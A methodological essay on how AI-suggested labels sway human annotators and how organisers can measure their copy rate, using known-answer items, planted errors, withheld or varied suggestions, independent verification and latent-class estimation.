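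*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a loop of this kind with about 31,000 intensive-care records. A model predicted which patients would die. When it wrongly predicted a death, that error could become the patient's label in the next round of training. The researchers called the probability of this happening the clinician's trust. In their scenario, the doctor gives up on treatment and the patient does die, but the simulation handles the label as if it had been copied. With full trust, the share of survivors whom the model predicted would die kept growing. Trust levels of 50 to 90% slowed the growth.

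The decline did not show up in AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. In a simulation with 50 updates, AUC stayed stable while false alarms multiplied, because the model ranked patients in much the same order but classed more and more of them as dying. Adam, Chang and colleagues later warned, in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), that a deteriorating model can also appear stable or improving when scored against the labels it has corrupted.

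Those simulations suggest that keeping the labels people gave before the model went into use is an easy precaution. Frequent updates did little extra harm when each new model also trained on the original data, but considerably more when old data was dropped. Label errors caused by the model were hard to find afterwards. On one dataset, three methods for spotting wrong labels found them less easily than random errors, and on another, none of the three found them any better than chance.

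Both sets of simulations assume that people leave errors in place. Sühr and colleagues tested this assumption with a puzzle in which people pack the most valuable set of items into a knapsack with a weight limit. They analysed 1,289 participants, some of whom saw suggestions from one of six models. The weakest model reached 72% of the best possible value, and people who saw its suggestions reached 89%. The strongest model reached 92%, and people who saw its suggestions reached 93%, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. A loop built on these results would improve and settle at about 92%.

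This is a counterexample to the downward spiral, but the conditions were favourable. Participants could see the value of the suggested packing next to the value of their own, whereas annotators have no running score. The researchers also trained their models on optimal solutions rather than on participants' answers, so they estimated the loop's effect without running the loop.

### The New York experiment

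Schroeder and colleagues measured how much showing suggestions to real annotators can inflate a model's score. They recruited 410 people through a website for paid research to tag excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines. Each annotator worked under one set of conditions and usually tagged about 20 excerpts. For the New York excerpts, a control group saw no suggestions, and three other groups saw GPT-4's tags: one as text, one as the same text with a note that the tags came from AI, and one as highlights.

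The researchers then calculated what share of GPT-4's suggested tags the annotators had also chosen, for three definitions of the group's decision:

| Annotators who had to choose the tag | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three forms of suggestion. Unanimous choices were most common with the highlights, at 38%. Another group saw text suggestions from a different model, Llama 3.1, and a majority chose 65% of them.

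To score the models, the researchers used F1, a measure that suits tags because most tags don't apply to most excerpts, so a model that never used a tag would have high accuracy. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's tags that the answer key confirms) with recall (the share of the key's tags that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model gives a tag to 20 excerpts and the key gives it to 10, with 8 in common, precision is 0.4, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.53, where a perfect match scores 1.

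Averaged over the 20 tags, GPT-4 scored .47 against the majority labels of the control group. The same output scored .79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. Llama's score also rose, from .44 to .79. The change varied greatly by tag. GPT-4's score rose from .28 to .82 for trust in community organisations but stayed at .81 for discussion of life after the pandemic.

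The suggestions also changed the conclusions a reader would draw about New Yorkers. In the control group's labels, four excerpts mentioned data as a reason for a decision about vaccination, making data the least common of three personal motivations. In the labels made with GPT-4's text suggestions, 19 excerpts did, which tied data for second.

Suggestions did not make annotators faster, although the researchers had predicted they would. The control group spent 54 seconds per excerpt, the two groups with text suggestions from GPT-4 spent 78 and 79, and the group with highlights spent 66. Two questions mixed in with the rest tested basic understanding, to check whether each annotator was paying attention. People failed 11.6% of these overall, with no significant difference between those with and without suggestions.

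This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that people stopped reading and clicked on whatever the model proposed, but it doesn't rule out some copying. The groups with suggestions had to rate how helpful the suggestions were for every excerpt, which could explain the extra time. The average time may also combine quick copies with slow judgements. The test questions were easy, since at least 13 of 15 earlier annotators had agreed on each answer, and a copier would pass any question for which the model suggested the expected tag.

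### Error or help

If the annotators were reading, the suggestions may have changed their minds, which isn't necessarily a mistake on a subjective task. With 20 tags to consider, annotators can easily overlook one that fits, and a tag counts only if three of five people notice it. The control group's labels are therefore a doubtful standard too. Annotators rated the suggestions between "somewhat" and "overall" helpful and said they felt more confident in their answers. Some of the rise from .47 to .79 could come from people recognising good tags they would otherwise have missed.

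Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that the model and the annotators may understand a tag differently. For example, GPT-4 may define health education differently from the people who read the excerpts. If so, annotators who follow its suggestions would adopt its definition, and the tag would no longer measure the same thing. This explanation fits the finding that GPT-4 and Llama matched each other better (.62) than either matched the control group. But the two models would also match each other well if both noticed tags that people overlooked.

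Suggested labels influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators assigned topics to transcripts, and the similarity between their labels and a language model's rose from 43.9% without suggestions to 71.5% with them. The paper concludes that the experts became anchored. The comparison shows that the suggestions caused the shift, but not that the experts' labels got worse.

When a question has a right answer, one can check whether people who agree with the model are correct. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors and crowdworkers on decisions about teaching. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who saw none. When shown the AI's label without an explanation, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and crowdworkers on about 76%.

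Subjective tags allow a weaker test, which compares the labels from groups shown different models' suggestions. If the suggestions merely help people notice what is there, the groups' labels should be much the same. If each group's labels instead follow the model whose suggestions it saw, the suggestions are doing more than helping people notice. Berzak's parser experiment used this design, and the labels followed the parser.

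Until someone runs such a test, the two scores for GPT-4 measure different things. The .47 measures how well it predicts the tags that a majority of readers choose unprompted, which a researcher needs to know before replacing those readers with the model. The .79 is its agreement with readers who have already seen its tags. That agreement may be enough for a tool that proposes tags for people to approve, but it isn't evidence that the model could do the tagging alone.

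## Collecting labels so that copying can be measured

Schroeder and colleagues could compare the two scores only because some of their annotators had worked without suggestions. An organiser who plans ahead can also estimate the copy rate itself by controlling what annotators see. The designs below are ordered roughly from those that disturb ordinary work least to those that replace it. Response times are too weak a signal to estimate the copy rate. An organiser who has only finished labels must infer it from patterns of agreement, which requires stronger assumptions.

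### Known-answer items

The simplest addition to an ordinary project is a set of known-answer items, whose true labels the organiser has established independently of the suggestion. On these items the organiser can count how often an annotator accepts right suggestions and how often wrong ones. The annotator in the running example accepts 95% of the right ones and 55% of the wrong ones. Copying contributes 50 percentage points to each figure. Careful work contributes the rest: half of 90% for right suggestions and half of 10% for wrong ones. With two labels and symmetric errors, the careful parts always add up to 1 − ε, whatever the annotator's accuracy, so

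acceptance of right suggestions + acceptance of wrong suggestions = 2ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + ε

and the copy rate is 0.95 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.50. An annotator who never copies gets 0 from this formula, however poor their judgement, and one who accepts everything gets 1.

With more than two labels the formula gives too low a figure, because a careful mistake seldom lands on the particular wrong label on the screen. If there are *k* labels and careful mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones, the formula becomes

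ε = acceptance of wrong suggestions − (rejection of right suggestions) / (*k* − 1)

With ten labels, the annotator in the example would accept 50.6% of wrong suggestions. The corrected formula would still give 50%, but the two-label version would give 46%.

Both versions misestimate the copy rate if the wrong suggestions are unusually hard to judge. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, the estimated copy rate for the same people would have been 51 percentage points higher using only the figures that broke a rule than using only the figures with wrong digits. The wrong suggestions should therefore be about as easy to reject as the right ones are to confirm. Each true label should also make up the same share of the items with wrong suggestions as of those with right ones, because an annotator may recognise some labels better than others.

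Chance matters too. With 50 right and 50 wrong suggestions, the standard error of the estimate is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 50 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 50) = 0.077

which gives a 95% margin of about 15 percentage points either way. An annotator who copies half the time could easily come out at 35% or 65%. Ten suggestions of each kind leave a margin of 34 points, and cutting it to 5 takes about 450 of each. Most of the uncertainty comes from the wrong suggestions, but showing 70 wrong and 30 right ones only reduces the margin from 15 points to 14.

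Estimating the average copy rate of a large group takes far fewer answers from each annotator than estimating one annotator's rate. If 100 annotators each see five right and five wrong suggestions, the margin on the average is about 5 percentage points, or somewhat more if annotators differ a lot. Beck and colleagues made a similar allowance when they planned their experiment, estimating a "design effect" of 1.25, which means they needed a quarter more answers than if all answers had been independent. They calculated that they needed at least 2,750 annotators.

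The main expense is establishing the true labels. Statistical offices called a collection of items with established true labels a "master set". Lyberg describes using one to select coders, find badly defined categories and notice when a coder's work deteriorates. Statistics Sweden built one for quality control in the 1970 census, but it turned out to be most useful for teaching, and coders spent two weeks on it before starting production work.

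### Planting wrong suggestions

An organiser who draws known-answer items at random from ordinary work has to check about 250 of them to find 50 wrong suggestions if the model is wrong 20% of the time, and about 1,000 if it is wrong 5% of the time. It takes less work to use items with established answers and show wrong suggestions on purpose.

Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, many countries require a system that inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

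Telling annotators about each planted error immediately is fair to them and keeps them from blaming the model for an error it didn't make. But it also trains them, so the copy rate may fall while the organiser is trying to measure it. The baggage paper investigates whether test images make people better at finding real, rare targets. If planted errors similarly make annotators better at catching real errors, the labels improve, but the measured copy rate no longer applies to work without planted errors. A reasonable compromise is to tell annotators at the start that some suggestions are deliberately wrong, and to reveal which ones at the end of each batch.

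Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some test images contain visual artefacts or show unrealistic situations, which could make threat image projection less effective. For annotation, the model's own past mistakes are a good source of realistic errors. The number of planted errors matters too, because if a model is wrong 5% of the time, planting 50 errors among 1,000 items would double the errors that annotators see.

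The organiser should record which suggestions were planted and, for those items, put the established labels in the final dataset instead of the annotators' answers. In the running example, keeping the annotators' answers would add about 28 wrong labels for every 50 planted errors. The organiser should also exclude the planted items from the agreement rate and the model's score.

### Withholding some suggestions

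An organiser who has no true labels can hide the suggestion on a random selection of items. If careful labels agree with the model on a share A0 of these items, and the annotator accepts a share A1 of the visible suggestions, the earlier formula for the agreement rate rearranges to

ε = (A1 − A0) / (1 − A0)

In the running example this is (0.87 − 0.74) / 0.26 = 0.50. The annotator disagrees with the model on 26% of items when the suggestion is hidden and on 13% when it is visible, so half of the disagreements disappear.

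If the annotator has already labelled 1,000 items with suggestions, hiding the suggestion on about 170 more gives the same 15-point margin as the 100 known-answer items. A smaller job split evenly needs about 400 items with suggestions and 400 without to reach that margin. The annotator has to label the items without suggestions from scratch, so the organiser loses any time that suggestions would have saved, but gets labels that no suggestion has influenced and can use them to evaluate the model.

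The formula assumes that annotators judge the items when they have nothing to copy, but some may guess instead. If the annotator in the example guessed at random on the half of the items they would otherwise have copied, agreement on hidden items would fall from 74% to 62%, and the formula would give a copy rate of 66%. Including a few easy items with known answers among the hidden ones would reveal the guessing.

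Organisers should also apply the formula to individual answers, not majority votes. For the New York experiment, it would give a "copy rate" of 68 to 78% with majority votes and 22 to 33% with unanimous choices. Neither figure estimates how often a person copied, because the number of votes a tag needs determines whether voting magnifies or shrinks the effect of copying.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to infer how often people followed an AI in studies that compared separate groups with and without advice. It calculates the ratio for each case, replaces negative ratios with zero, and averages the results. It also uses zero for cases where everyone in the group without advice already agreed with the AI. Negative ratios can arise by chance, so replacing them with zero raises the average, while counting the unanimous cases as zero lowers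 it. Adding up all the answers before dividing avoids both problems.

### Varying the suggestion

A more intrusive design replaces the model's suggestion with a different label on some randomly chosen items. Only copied answers change with the suggestion, so the careful part cancels out when the organiser subtracts:

ε = (how often annotators choose a label when it is the suggestion) − (how often they choose it when another label is)

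The annotator in the example gives the model's label on 87% of items when that label is suggested and on 37% when the other label is suggested, a difference of 50 percentage points. The organiser can use the formula without true labels, and it works with any level of annotator accuracy and any number of labels.

It also needs the fewest special items. These are the approximate numbers for a 15-point margin on one annotator whose copy rate is 50%:

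| Design | Special items | Ordinary items for comparison | Cost of each special item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 50 with right suggestions, 50 with wrong ones | None | Establishing the true label |
| Withheld suggestions | 170 | 1,000 | Labelling from scratch |
| Varied suggestions | 40 | 1,000 | Labelling again afterwards |

The last drawback is that most of the altered suggestions are wrong. In the example, about 18 of the 40 resulting labels would be wrong too, so someone who sees no suggestion should label those items again. Annotators should also know in advance that some suggestions don't come from the model.

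Eckman used this idea when she altered lists of homes before giving them to survey workers. Her dissertation also reports figures from a smaller study with Frauke Kreuter in two Michigan cities. Leaving a home off the list lowered its chance of being recorded by 13.4 percentage points, and workers confirmed 17% of the false entries. These figures are consistent, because the 13.4 points estimate the list's influence, while the 17% also includes mistakes the workers might have made without a list.

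Some of the listers Eckman interviewed explained why they had trusted the list. In a locked building, for example, they could not count the homes and had no other information. Annotators can be in the same position when an image is too blurred or a text too short to judge, and motivating them will not help. Eckman also expected listers to rely less on a list with many errors, so she varied the number of alterations between areas. An organiser can likewise vary the number of altered suggestions to check whether the alterations themselves change the copy rate.

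### What the estimates count as copying

Copy rates estimated from known-answer items, withheld suggestions and varied suggestions all include anchoring as well as copying. Suppose an annotator copies 30% of suggestions and judges the rest, but accepts the suggestion on 29% of the judged items where they would otherwise have disagreed. All three formulas would give a copy rate of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.29 ≈ 0.50, or 50%. The estimate from withheld suggestions also includes cases where the suggestion helped, such as when a suggested tag reminds the annotator of something they had overlooked.

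Varying the suggestion can separate copying from anchoring. A copier will return an absurd label as readily as a plausible one, but someone who reads the item will reject the absurd one. In this example, absurd suggestions would shift the answers by about 30 points and plausible ones by 50, and the difference would measure anchoring. The same reasoning explains why easy errors limit how much copying there could have been in the emissions experiment. The test isn't perfect, because an absurd label may catch the eye of someone who was about to click "accept".

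### Coders who cannot see the first code

Censuses dealt with the problem by adopting independent verification, in which coders don't see the first code and so can't copy it. A rule such as a majority vote decides the final code. Lyberg writes that offices using paper forms could cover up the first code, photocopy the forms, or have coders write on separate sheets. Covering the code was clumsy, photocopying was expensive, and separate sheets worked best. Annotation software only has to leave the first label off the screen.

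The US used a three-way scheme for its 1960 census, in which three coders coded each case. If at least two agreed, their code stood, and cases with three different codes needed special treatment. In 1970, the US and Sweden both used a two-way scheme, in which a third coder coded a case only if the first two disagreed. This gives the same result with less work, because a third code cannot change the majority when the first two agree. Careful annotators like those in the running example would disagree on 18% of items, so the two-way scheme would take an average of 2.18 labels per item instead of 3. Under either scheme, 97% of the final labels would be right.

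This is still more than double the work of labelling once. Cost kept Sweden from using independent verification throughout its 1970 census. Lyberg adds that independent verification is slower and more disruptive than checking a visible code, and that offices using it tend to notice later when a coder's work is getting worse. But it finds more errors and gives a clearer picture of them.

Agreement between independent coders doesn't prove they are right. Lyberg cites tests on occupation codes in which the majority code was wrong in 0.7 to 1.8% of cases, though a single expert decided what counted as wrong. Coders can make the same mistake if they all miss the same instruction. In one example from cause-of-death coding, diagnosis X has code 111, but a later instruction changes this to 123 if diagnosis Y is also present. Two coders who miss the later instruction will outvote a third who reads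 it. Staff at the US health department tested whether poor coders harmed good ones in this way and found no support for the idea. Lyberg thought it must still happen occasionally, especially when new instructions arrive during a census.

### Asking for the person's answer first

One person can supply both an independent label and a reaction to the suggestion. The annotator answers, then sees the suggestion and may revise the answer, and the software stores both versions. An organiser can then calculate reliance, which Guo and colleagues define as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer.

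Guo and colleagues use the definition to separate following an AI too often from following it on the wrong items. Suppose that an annotator gives a careful answer to each of the 1,000 items in the running example, and then switches to the suggestion on half of the 260 items where the two differ, chosen at random. The suggestion is right on 80 of the 260, and the annotator's first answer is right on the other 180. Three final scores are worth comparing:

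- Someone who could always tell which answer was right would switch on exactly those 80 items and end up with 980 right answers.
- Someone with the same ability who had to switch on 130 items would accept the 80 right suggestions and 50 wrong ones, ending up with 930.
- The annotator who switches at random on 130 items ends up with 850.

The drop from 980 to 930 is "reliance loss", caused by switching too often. The drop from 930 to 850 is "discrimination loss", caused by switching on the wrong items. The two losses need different remedies, since a general warning about the model may make people follow it less often without helping them see when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with questions from a law school entrance test and found that people had relied on the AI more than was ideal, but that nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

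Pathologists and other experts worked in this order in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, and the researchers checked whether seeing an AI's estimate moved them across a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38. The paper reports the 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%, which stayed about the same under time pressure. The rate would be higher if it covered only disagreements, because the 560 assessments include those where the expert already agreed with the AI. It also leaves out estimates that moved towards the AI's without crossing the threshold.

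Such a study mostly measures whether a suggestion can change a considered answer, because people have already judged the item when the suggestion appears. Someone who hardly ever changes their own answer in the study might still copy half of the suggestions in ordinary work, where they come first. Asking for an answer first also takes as long as labelling without a model. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton compared the two orders in an experiment on predicting rearrests and found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues think that conclusion should be re-examined, because the best attainable scores differed between the two groups.

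A long gap between the first and final answers creates another problem, because people contradict themselves even without advice. Lyberg mentions coders who gave a different code to more than 10% of cases when they coded the same material twice. Suppose that the annotator in the running example forgets the first answers, ignores the suggestions and judges all 1,000 items again, and that all their mistakes are random slips. The new answer would match the suggestion on 90 of the 260 items where the first answer did not, an apparent reliance of 35%. Asking some people to answer twice without seeing a suggestion would show how much of the switching is due to this inconsistency.

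### Advice or independent answers

If people answer first anyway, the organiser may do better to keep the suggestion hidden and combine their answers with the model's. Berger and colleagues tested this with a "hybrid confirmation tree". A person and an AI answer separately, and if they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides. This is the two-way census scheme with an AI as one of the first two coders.

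Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets covering medical diagnosis, false news, fake reviews and other tasks. The datasets contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. None of these people had worked in a tree, so the researchers simulated it by pairing people who had answered the same case without AI help. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

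The difference came from how the two methods settled disagreements. When the AI was right and a person had disagreed with it, people who received its advice adopted its answer 34% of the time, while the second person in the tree sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who received advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time, while the second person in the tree rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

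The comparison favours the tree in one respect, because the tree used a second person in 20 to 49% of cases and the advice condition never did. Some of the gain may come from this extra work rather than from independence. When the AI explained its advice, the tree still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons. But the tree depends on people who can do the task unaided, and it did worse in three comparisons, all on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

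If all the answers are independent, the tree's accuracy is the same whichever person goes first. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most expensive experts for the disagreements, since only some items reach that stage. Lyberg's advice to have the best coders go first applies when checkers can see the earlier code.

In the running example, careful annotators in a tree would produce labels that are 95.4% accurate, using 1.26 human labels per item. But of the 46 wrong labels in every 1,000, 38 would match the model's mistakes, because its label counts as a vote. Scored against these labels, the model would appear to be 83% accurate instead of 80%. Another model that is 85% accurate and makes unrelated mistakes would score 82%, so the worse model would score slightly higher. The tree's labels are good enough for many uses, but to compare models the organiser needs labels decided without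 any of those models' votes.

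## Estimating the copy rate from agreement patterns alone

People often don't think about copying until the labels are finished. By then, every annotator has seen every suggestion, nobody has established any true labels, and the only evidence is a record of who kept which suggestion. If several people labelled each item, you can still use that record to estimate roughly how often they copied, because the other annotators' answers help identify the wrong suggestions.

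Lockhart and colleagues start from the observation that a user who keeps agreeing with a classifier's labels even when they are probably wrong is probably not engaging with the task. The annotator in the running example, who copies half the time, accepts 55% of wrong suggestions, while an equally skilled annotator who never copies accepts 10%. One accepted wrong suggestion therefore multiplies the odds that it came from the copier by 5.5. For right suggestions the rates are 95% and 90%, so an acceptance raises the odds by only 6%. A rejection halves the odds whether the suggestion was right or wrong, because the copier rejects both kinds half as often.

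Research on databases that copy from one another uses the same asymmetry. *Data Fusion* (2015) treats shared false values as evidence of copying because two independent sources seldom give the same false value. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources both give "Atlantic" for New Jersey, a value with a 1% chance of being true. That match multiplies the odds of copying by about 49, whereas a shared true value multiplies them by about 1.01. The first figure is so high because the calculation allows for 50 possible false values, which makes a chance match rare, whereas with only two labels any two wrong answers match.

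### The likelihood of a copy rate

For each item, let *p* be the probability that a careful label would agree with the suggestion. The annotator then

- agrees with the suggestion with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*,
- disagrees with it with probability (1 − ε)(1 − *p*).

Multiplying these probabilities over all of an annotator's items gives the likelihood of a copy rate, and the estimate is the ε that makes it largest. Taking logarithms and setting the slope to zero gives

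sum over accepted suggestions of (1 − *p*) / (ε + (1 − ε)*p*) = (number of rejected suggestions) / (1 − ε)

If the *p* values are known, the likelihood has a single peak, which a spreadsheet can find by trying values of ε between 0 and 1. If the left side is smaller than the right at ε = 0, the estimate is 0. Accepted suggestions with a lower *p* add more to the left side. Rejected suggestions affect the estimate only through their number, so it made no difference above whether they were right or wrong.

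If *p* were the same on every item, the solution would be the formula for withheld suggestions, with *p* in place of A0. Here the organiser has not withheld any suggestions and must work out *p* from estimates of the true labels. Those estimates depend on the weight given to each annotator's answers, which should depend on how often the annotator copies. SURF therefore adds the copy rates to Dawid and Skene's loop and updates each set of estimates in turn. For the same reason, *Scaling up Copy Detection* re-estimates true values, source accuracy and copying in rounds.

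### Treating careful annotators as faultless

Lockhart and colleagues set *p* to the estimated probability that the model's label is correct. This assumes that an annotator who judges an item always gets it right. Other methods make the same assumption. MACE, which scores annotators' reliability, assumes that anyone who isn't spamming gives the correct label, and *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) calls this "an intentional simplification".

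The bias is easy to calculate when the label posteriors are nearly certain. Accepting a right suggestion then has almost no effect on the estimate, because a faultless annotator would have accepted it too. Only accepted wrong suggestions count as evidence for copying, while every rejection counts against it, so the estimate becomes

ε = (accepted wrong suggestions) / (accepted wrong suggestions + all rejected suggestions)

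In the running example, this estimate is 110 / (110 + 130), or about 46%, while the true copy rate is 50%. An annotator of the same skill who never copies accepts 20 wrong suggestions and rejects 260 suggestions in all, so the estimate is 20 / (20 + 260), or about 7% instead of 0. If careful labels are only 60% accurate, the estimate for an annotator who never copies is 80 / (80 + 440), or about 15%.

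The shortcut counts mistakes an annotator makes while judging carefully as copies if they happen to match the model's, which raises the estimate. It also leaves out how rarely a copier rejects right suggestions, which lowers the estimate. An annotator with 90% accuracy who judged every item would reject 80 of the 800 right suggestions, but the annotator in the example rejects only 40, and that shortfall is evidence of copying.

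| True copy rate | Estimate if careful labels are 90% accurate | Estimate if they are 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 15% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 46% | 39% |
| 80% | 76% | 67% |

The errors cancel when the copy rate equals the model's error rate divided by its accuracy, here 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%, whatever the annotator's skill. The shortcut overestimates lower copy rates and underestimates higher ones. With a good model, nearly all copy rates that matter are above this point, so the shortcut underestimates them. If the model were 95% accurate, the shortcut would estimate a copy rate of only 28% for the annotator who copies half the time.

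The shortcut can also rank annotators in the wrong order. With the 80% accurate model, the estimated copy rate is 15% for an annotator with 60% accuracy who never copies, but 14% for one with 90% accuracy who copies a tenth of the time. An organiser who warned people in order of their estimated copy rates would start with the one who never copies.

### Calculating *p* from the annotator's own errors

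The repair is to allow for the annotator's mistakes. If the suggestion is *m*, then

*p* = sum over labels *l* of (probability that the true label is *l*) × π(*l*, *m*)

where π is the annotator's careful confusion matrix. In the running example, *p* is 0.9 where the suggestion is right and 0.1 where it is wrong. At ε = 0.5, the left side of the likelihood equation is 760 × 0.1 / 0.95 + 110 × 0.9 / 0.55 = 260. The right side is 130 / 0.5 = 260, so the estimate is exactly 50%.

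The matrix must describe careful labels only. An ordinary tally of the annotator's answers includes the copies and makes the annotator look 85% accurate, and using that figure gives a copy rate of 53%. To separate the two kinds of answer, the organiser can calculate for each accepted suggestion

probability that it was copied = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)*p*)

The probability that the annotator copied is 53% for an accepted right suggestion in the example and 91% for an accepted wrong one. It is always zero for a rejected suggestion. The organiser averages these probabilities over all items to get the new copy rate, and builds the new confusion matrix by weighting each answer by the probability that it was not copied. The organiser repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In the example, 53% of 760 and 91% of 110 come to 400 and 100 copies, as in the original table.

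A second repair is to leave out an annotator's own answers when calculating the label posteriors used to estimate that annotator's *p*. SURF includes those answers, so accepting a suggestion makes it look more likely to be right, which makes the acceptance look more justified. In the extreme case of one annotator per item, the running example's posteriors would be 87% for accepted suggestions and 31% for rejected ones, and the shortcut would give a copy rate of zero.

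### What the record has to contain

Even with the right formula, the data may not determine the copy rate. Statisticians call a quantity identified if, given unlimited data, only one value of it could have produced the observed pattern. A single annotator's copy rate is not identified, because an 87% agreement rate is consistent with anything from no copying to a great deal of it.

Nor are two annotators enough. Two people like the one in the running example both accept a suggestion on 78.25% of items. Two people who never copy, whose careful labels are 90.3% accurate and who check a model that is 95.9% accurate, produce the same figure. They also have the same individual acceptance rates, so the two explanations fit equally well however many items there are. A third annotator separates them. Out of 1,000 items:

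| Annotators who accept the suggestion | Half of answers copied, model 80% accurate | No copying, model 96% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 719 | 706 |
| Two | 190 | 228 |
| One | 73 | 34 |
| None | 18 | 31 |

When nobody copies, all three annotators usually reject a wrong suggestion. Copiers accept some wrong suggestions and reject others at random, so the annotators disagree more often.

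The algebra shows why three annotators are enough. Let *a* be the model's accuracy and Δ the gap between an annotator's acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions, here 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40. The covariance of two annotators' acceptances, which measures how much they vary together, is *a*(1 − *a*)Δ². A larger gap with fewer model errors can produce the same value, so the covariance alone cannot determine both *a* and Δ. A third annotator adds a second quantity, *a*(1 − *a*)(1 − 2*a*)Δ³, which combines *a* and Δ differently. We can solve for *a* and Δ from these two quantities, then use the overall acceptance rate to find the separate rates of 95% and 55%. Their sum minus 1 is the copy rate, as with known-answer items.

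Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, give the general result for two labels: three annotators suffice if each one's answers carry some information and the answers are conditionally independent. Copiers' answers are not independent given only the true label, but in the mixture model they are independent given both the true label and the suggestion. Swapping the two true labels throughout would produce the same data, so Hanada and Futami rule out the swap by requiring, for example, that one chosen annotator gives the positive label more often to positive items than to negative ones. In the running example, the swap would leave the copy rate at 50% but make the estimated labels wrong wherever they had been right.

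They also show how two annotators can be enough. The organiser divides items into two groups by the model's score. If the groups contain different shares of each true label and annotators make errors at the same rates in both, the extra comparison replaces the third annotator. To estimate copying, one could compare the model's high-confidence suggestions with its low-confidence ones, which should be wrong more often. But annotators would have to copy and err at the same rates in both groups, which is doubtful if they can see the model's confidence or if the items on which the model has low confidence are also harder for people.

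The model must also make enough mistakes. If an organiser knew the true labels for 1,000 items, the 95% margin of error on the running example's copy rate would be about 7 percentage points with an 80% accurate model, 14 with a 95% accurate one and 31 with a 99% accurate one. Having to estimate the labels widens these margins. With a very accurate model, it makes sense to estimate one copy rate for a whole group of annotators.

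The hardest condition to check is that the mistakes annotators make when they don't copy are unrelated to the model's. Suppose annotators never copy, but are right on 90% of the items the model gets right and only 60% of those it gets wrong, because the same items are hard for everybody. They accept 90% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones, so their estimated copy rate is 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 30%. Annotators who copied 30% of the time, and were otherwise 86% accurate whether or not the model was right, would produce the same acceptance rates. Each combination of acceptances and rejections would be as common in one case as in the other, however many people labelled each item.

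A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the estimated copy rate is right. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests without knowing who is ill. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which gave related results among patients with the disease. They then fitted a model that treated all four as independent. Standard checks flagged the related pair in only 10 to 12% of datasets, and flagged an independent pair in 50 to 65%.

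Allowing for such relationships works better when researchers know which ones exist. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found substantial improvements when they specified which tests were related. When the relationships had to be inferred from the data, the statistical model often failed to converge if they were complex. An organiser who has kept the labelling model's suggestions knows one source of dependence between annotators, but usually doesn't know which items are hard for both people and that model.

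### When most annotators copy

In principle, three annotators who judge even a few of their items are enough to identify the copy rate. In practice, the estimate can go badly wrong if nearly everyone copies a lot. Estimation usually begins with a majority vote, and copied votes make the model look right. This table shows the first estimates when three annotators, all like the one in the running example apart from their copy rate, label a very large number of items and the organiser treats their majority vote as the truth:

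| True copy rate | Model's apparent accuracy | Estimate with the shortcut | Estimate after calculating *p* from the annotator's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% | 8% | 2% |
| 25% | 84% | 15% | 13% |
| 50% | 91% | 16% | 20% |
| 80% | 98% | 10% | 27% |

When the majority vote is used as the true label, annotators who copy 80% of the time look almost the same as annotators who never copy. The best evidence of copying is that an annotator accepted a wrong suggestion, but if most annotators accepted it, the vote marks it as right. The vote marks as wrong only the few suggestions that most annotators happened to reject.

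Later rounds can correct some of this underestimate. At a true copy rate of 50%, a second round using the annotators' own errors raises the estimate from 20% to 26%, and further rounds raise it more. But heavy copying also leaves less evidence. At a copy rate of 80%, three annotators labeling 1,000 items produce 17 on which exactly one of them accepts the suggestion. A team that never copied, with 95% accurate careful labels and a 99.5% accurate model, would have the same pairwise figures but produce 7 such items. If every annotator copied every suggestion, the data would be identical to data from perfect annotators checking a perfect model.

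Methods that ignore copying do even worse, because they treat agreement as evidence of skill. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, explain that high correlation between two independent sources suggests both are accurate, but that this inference "breaks down completely" when the sources are strongly dependent.

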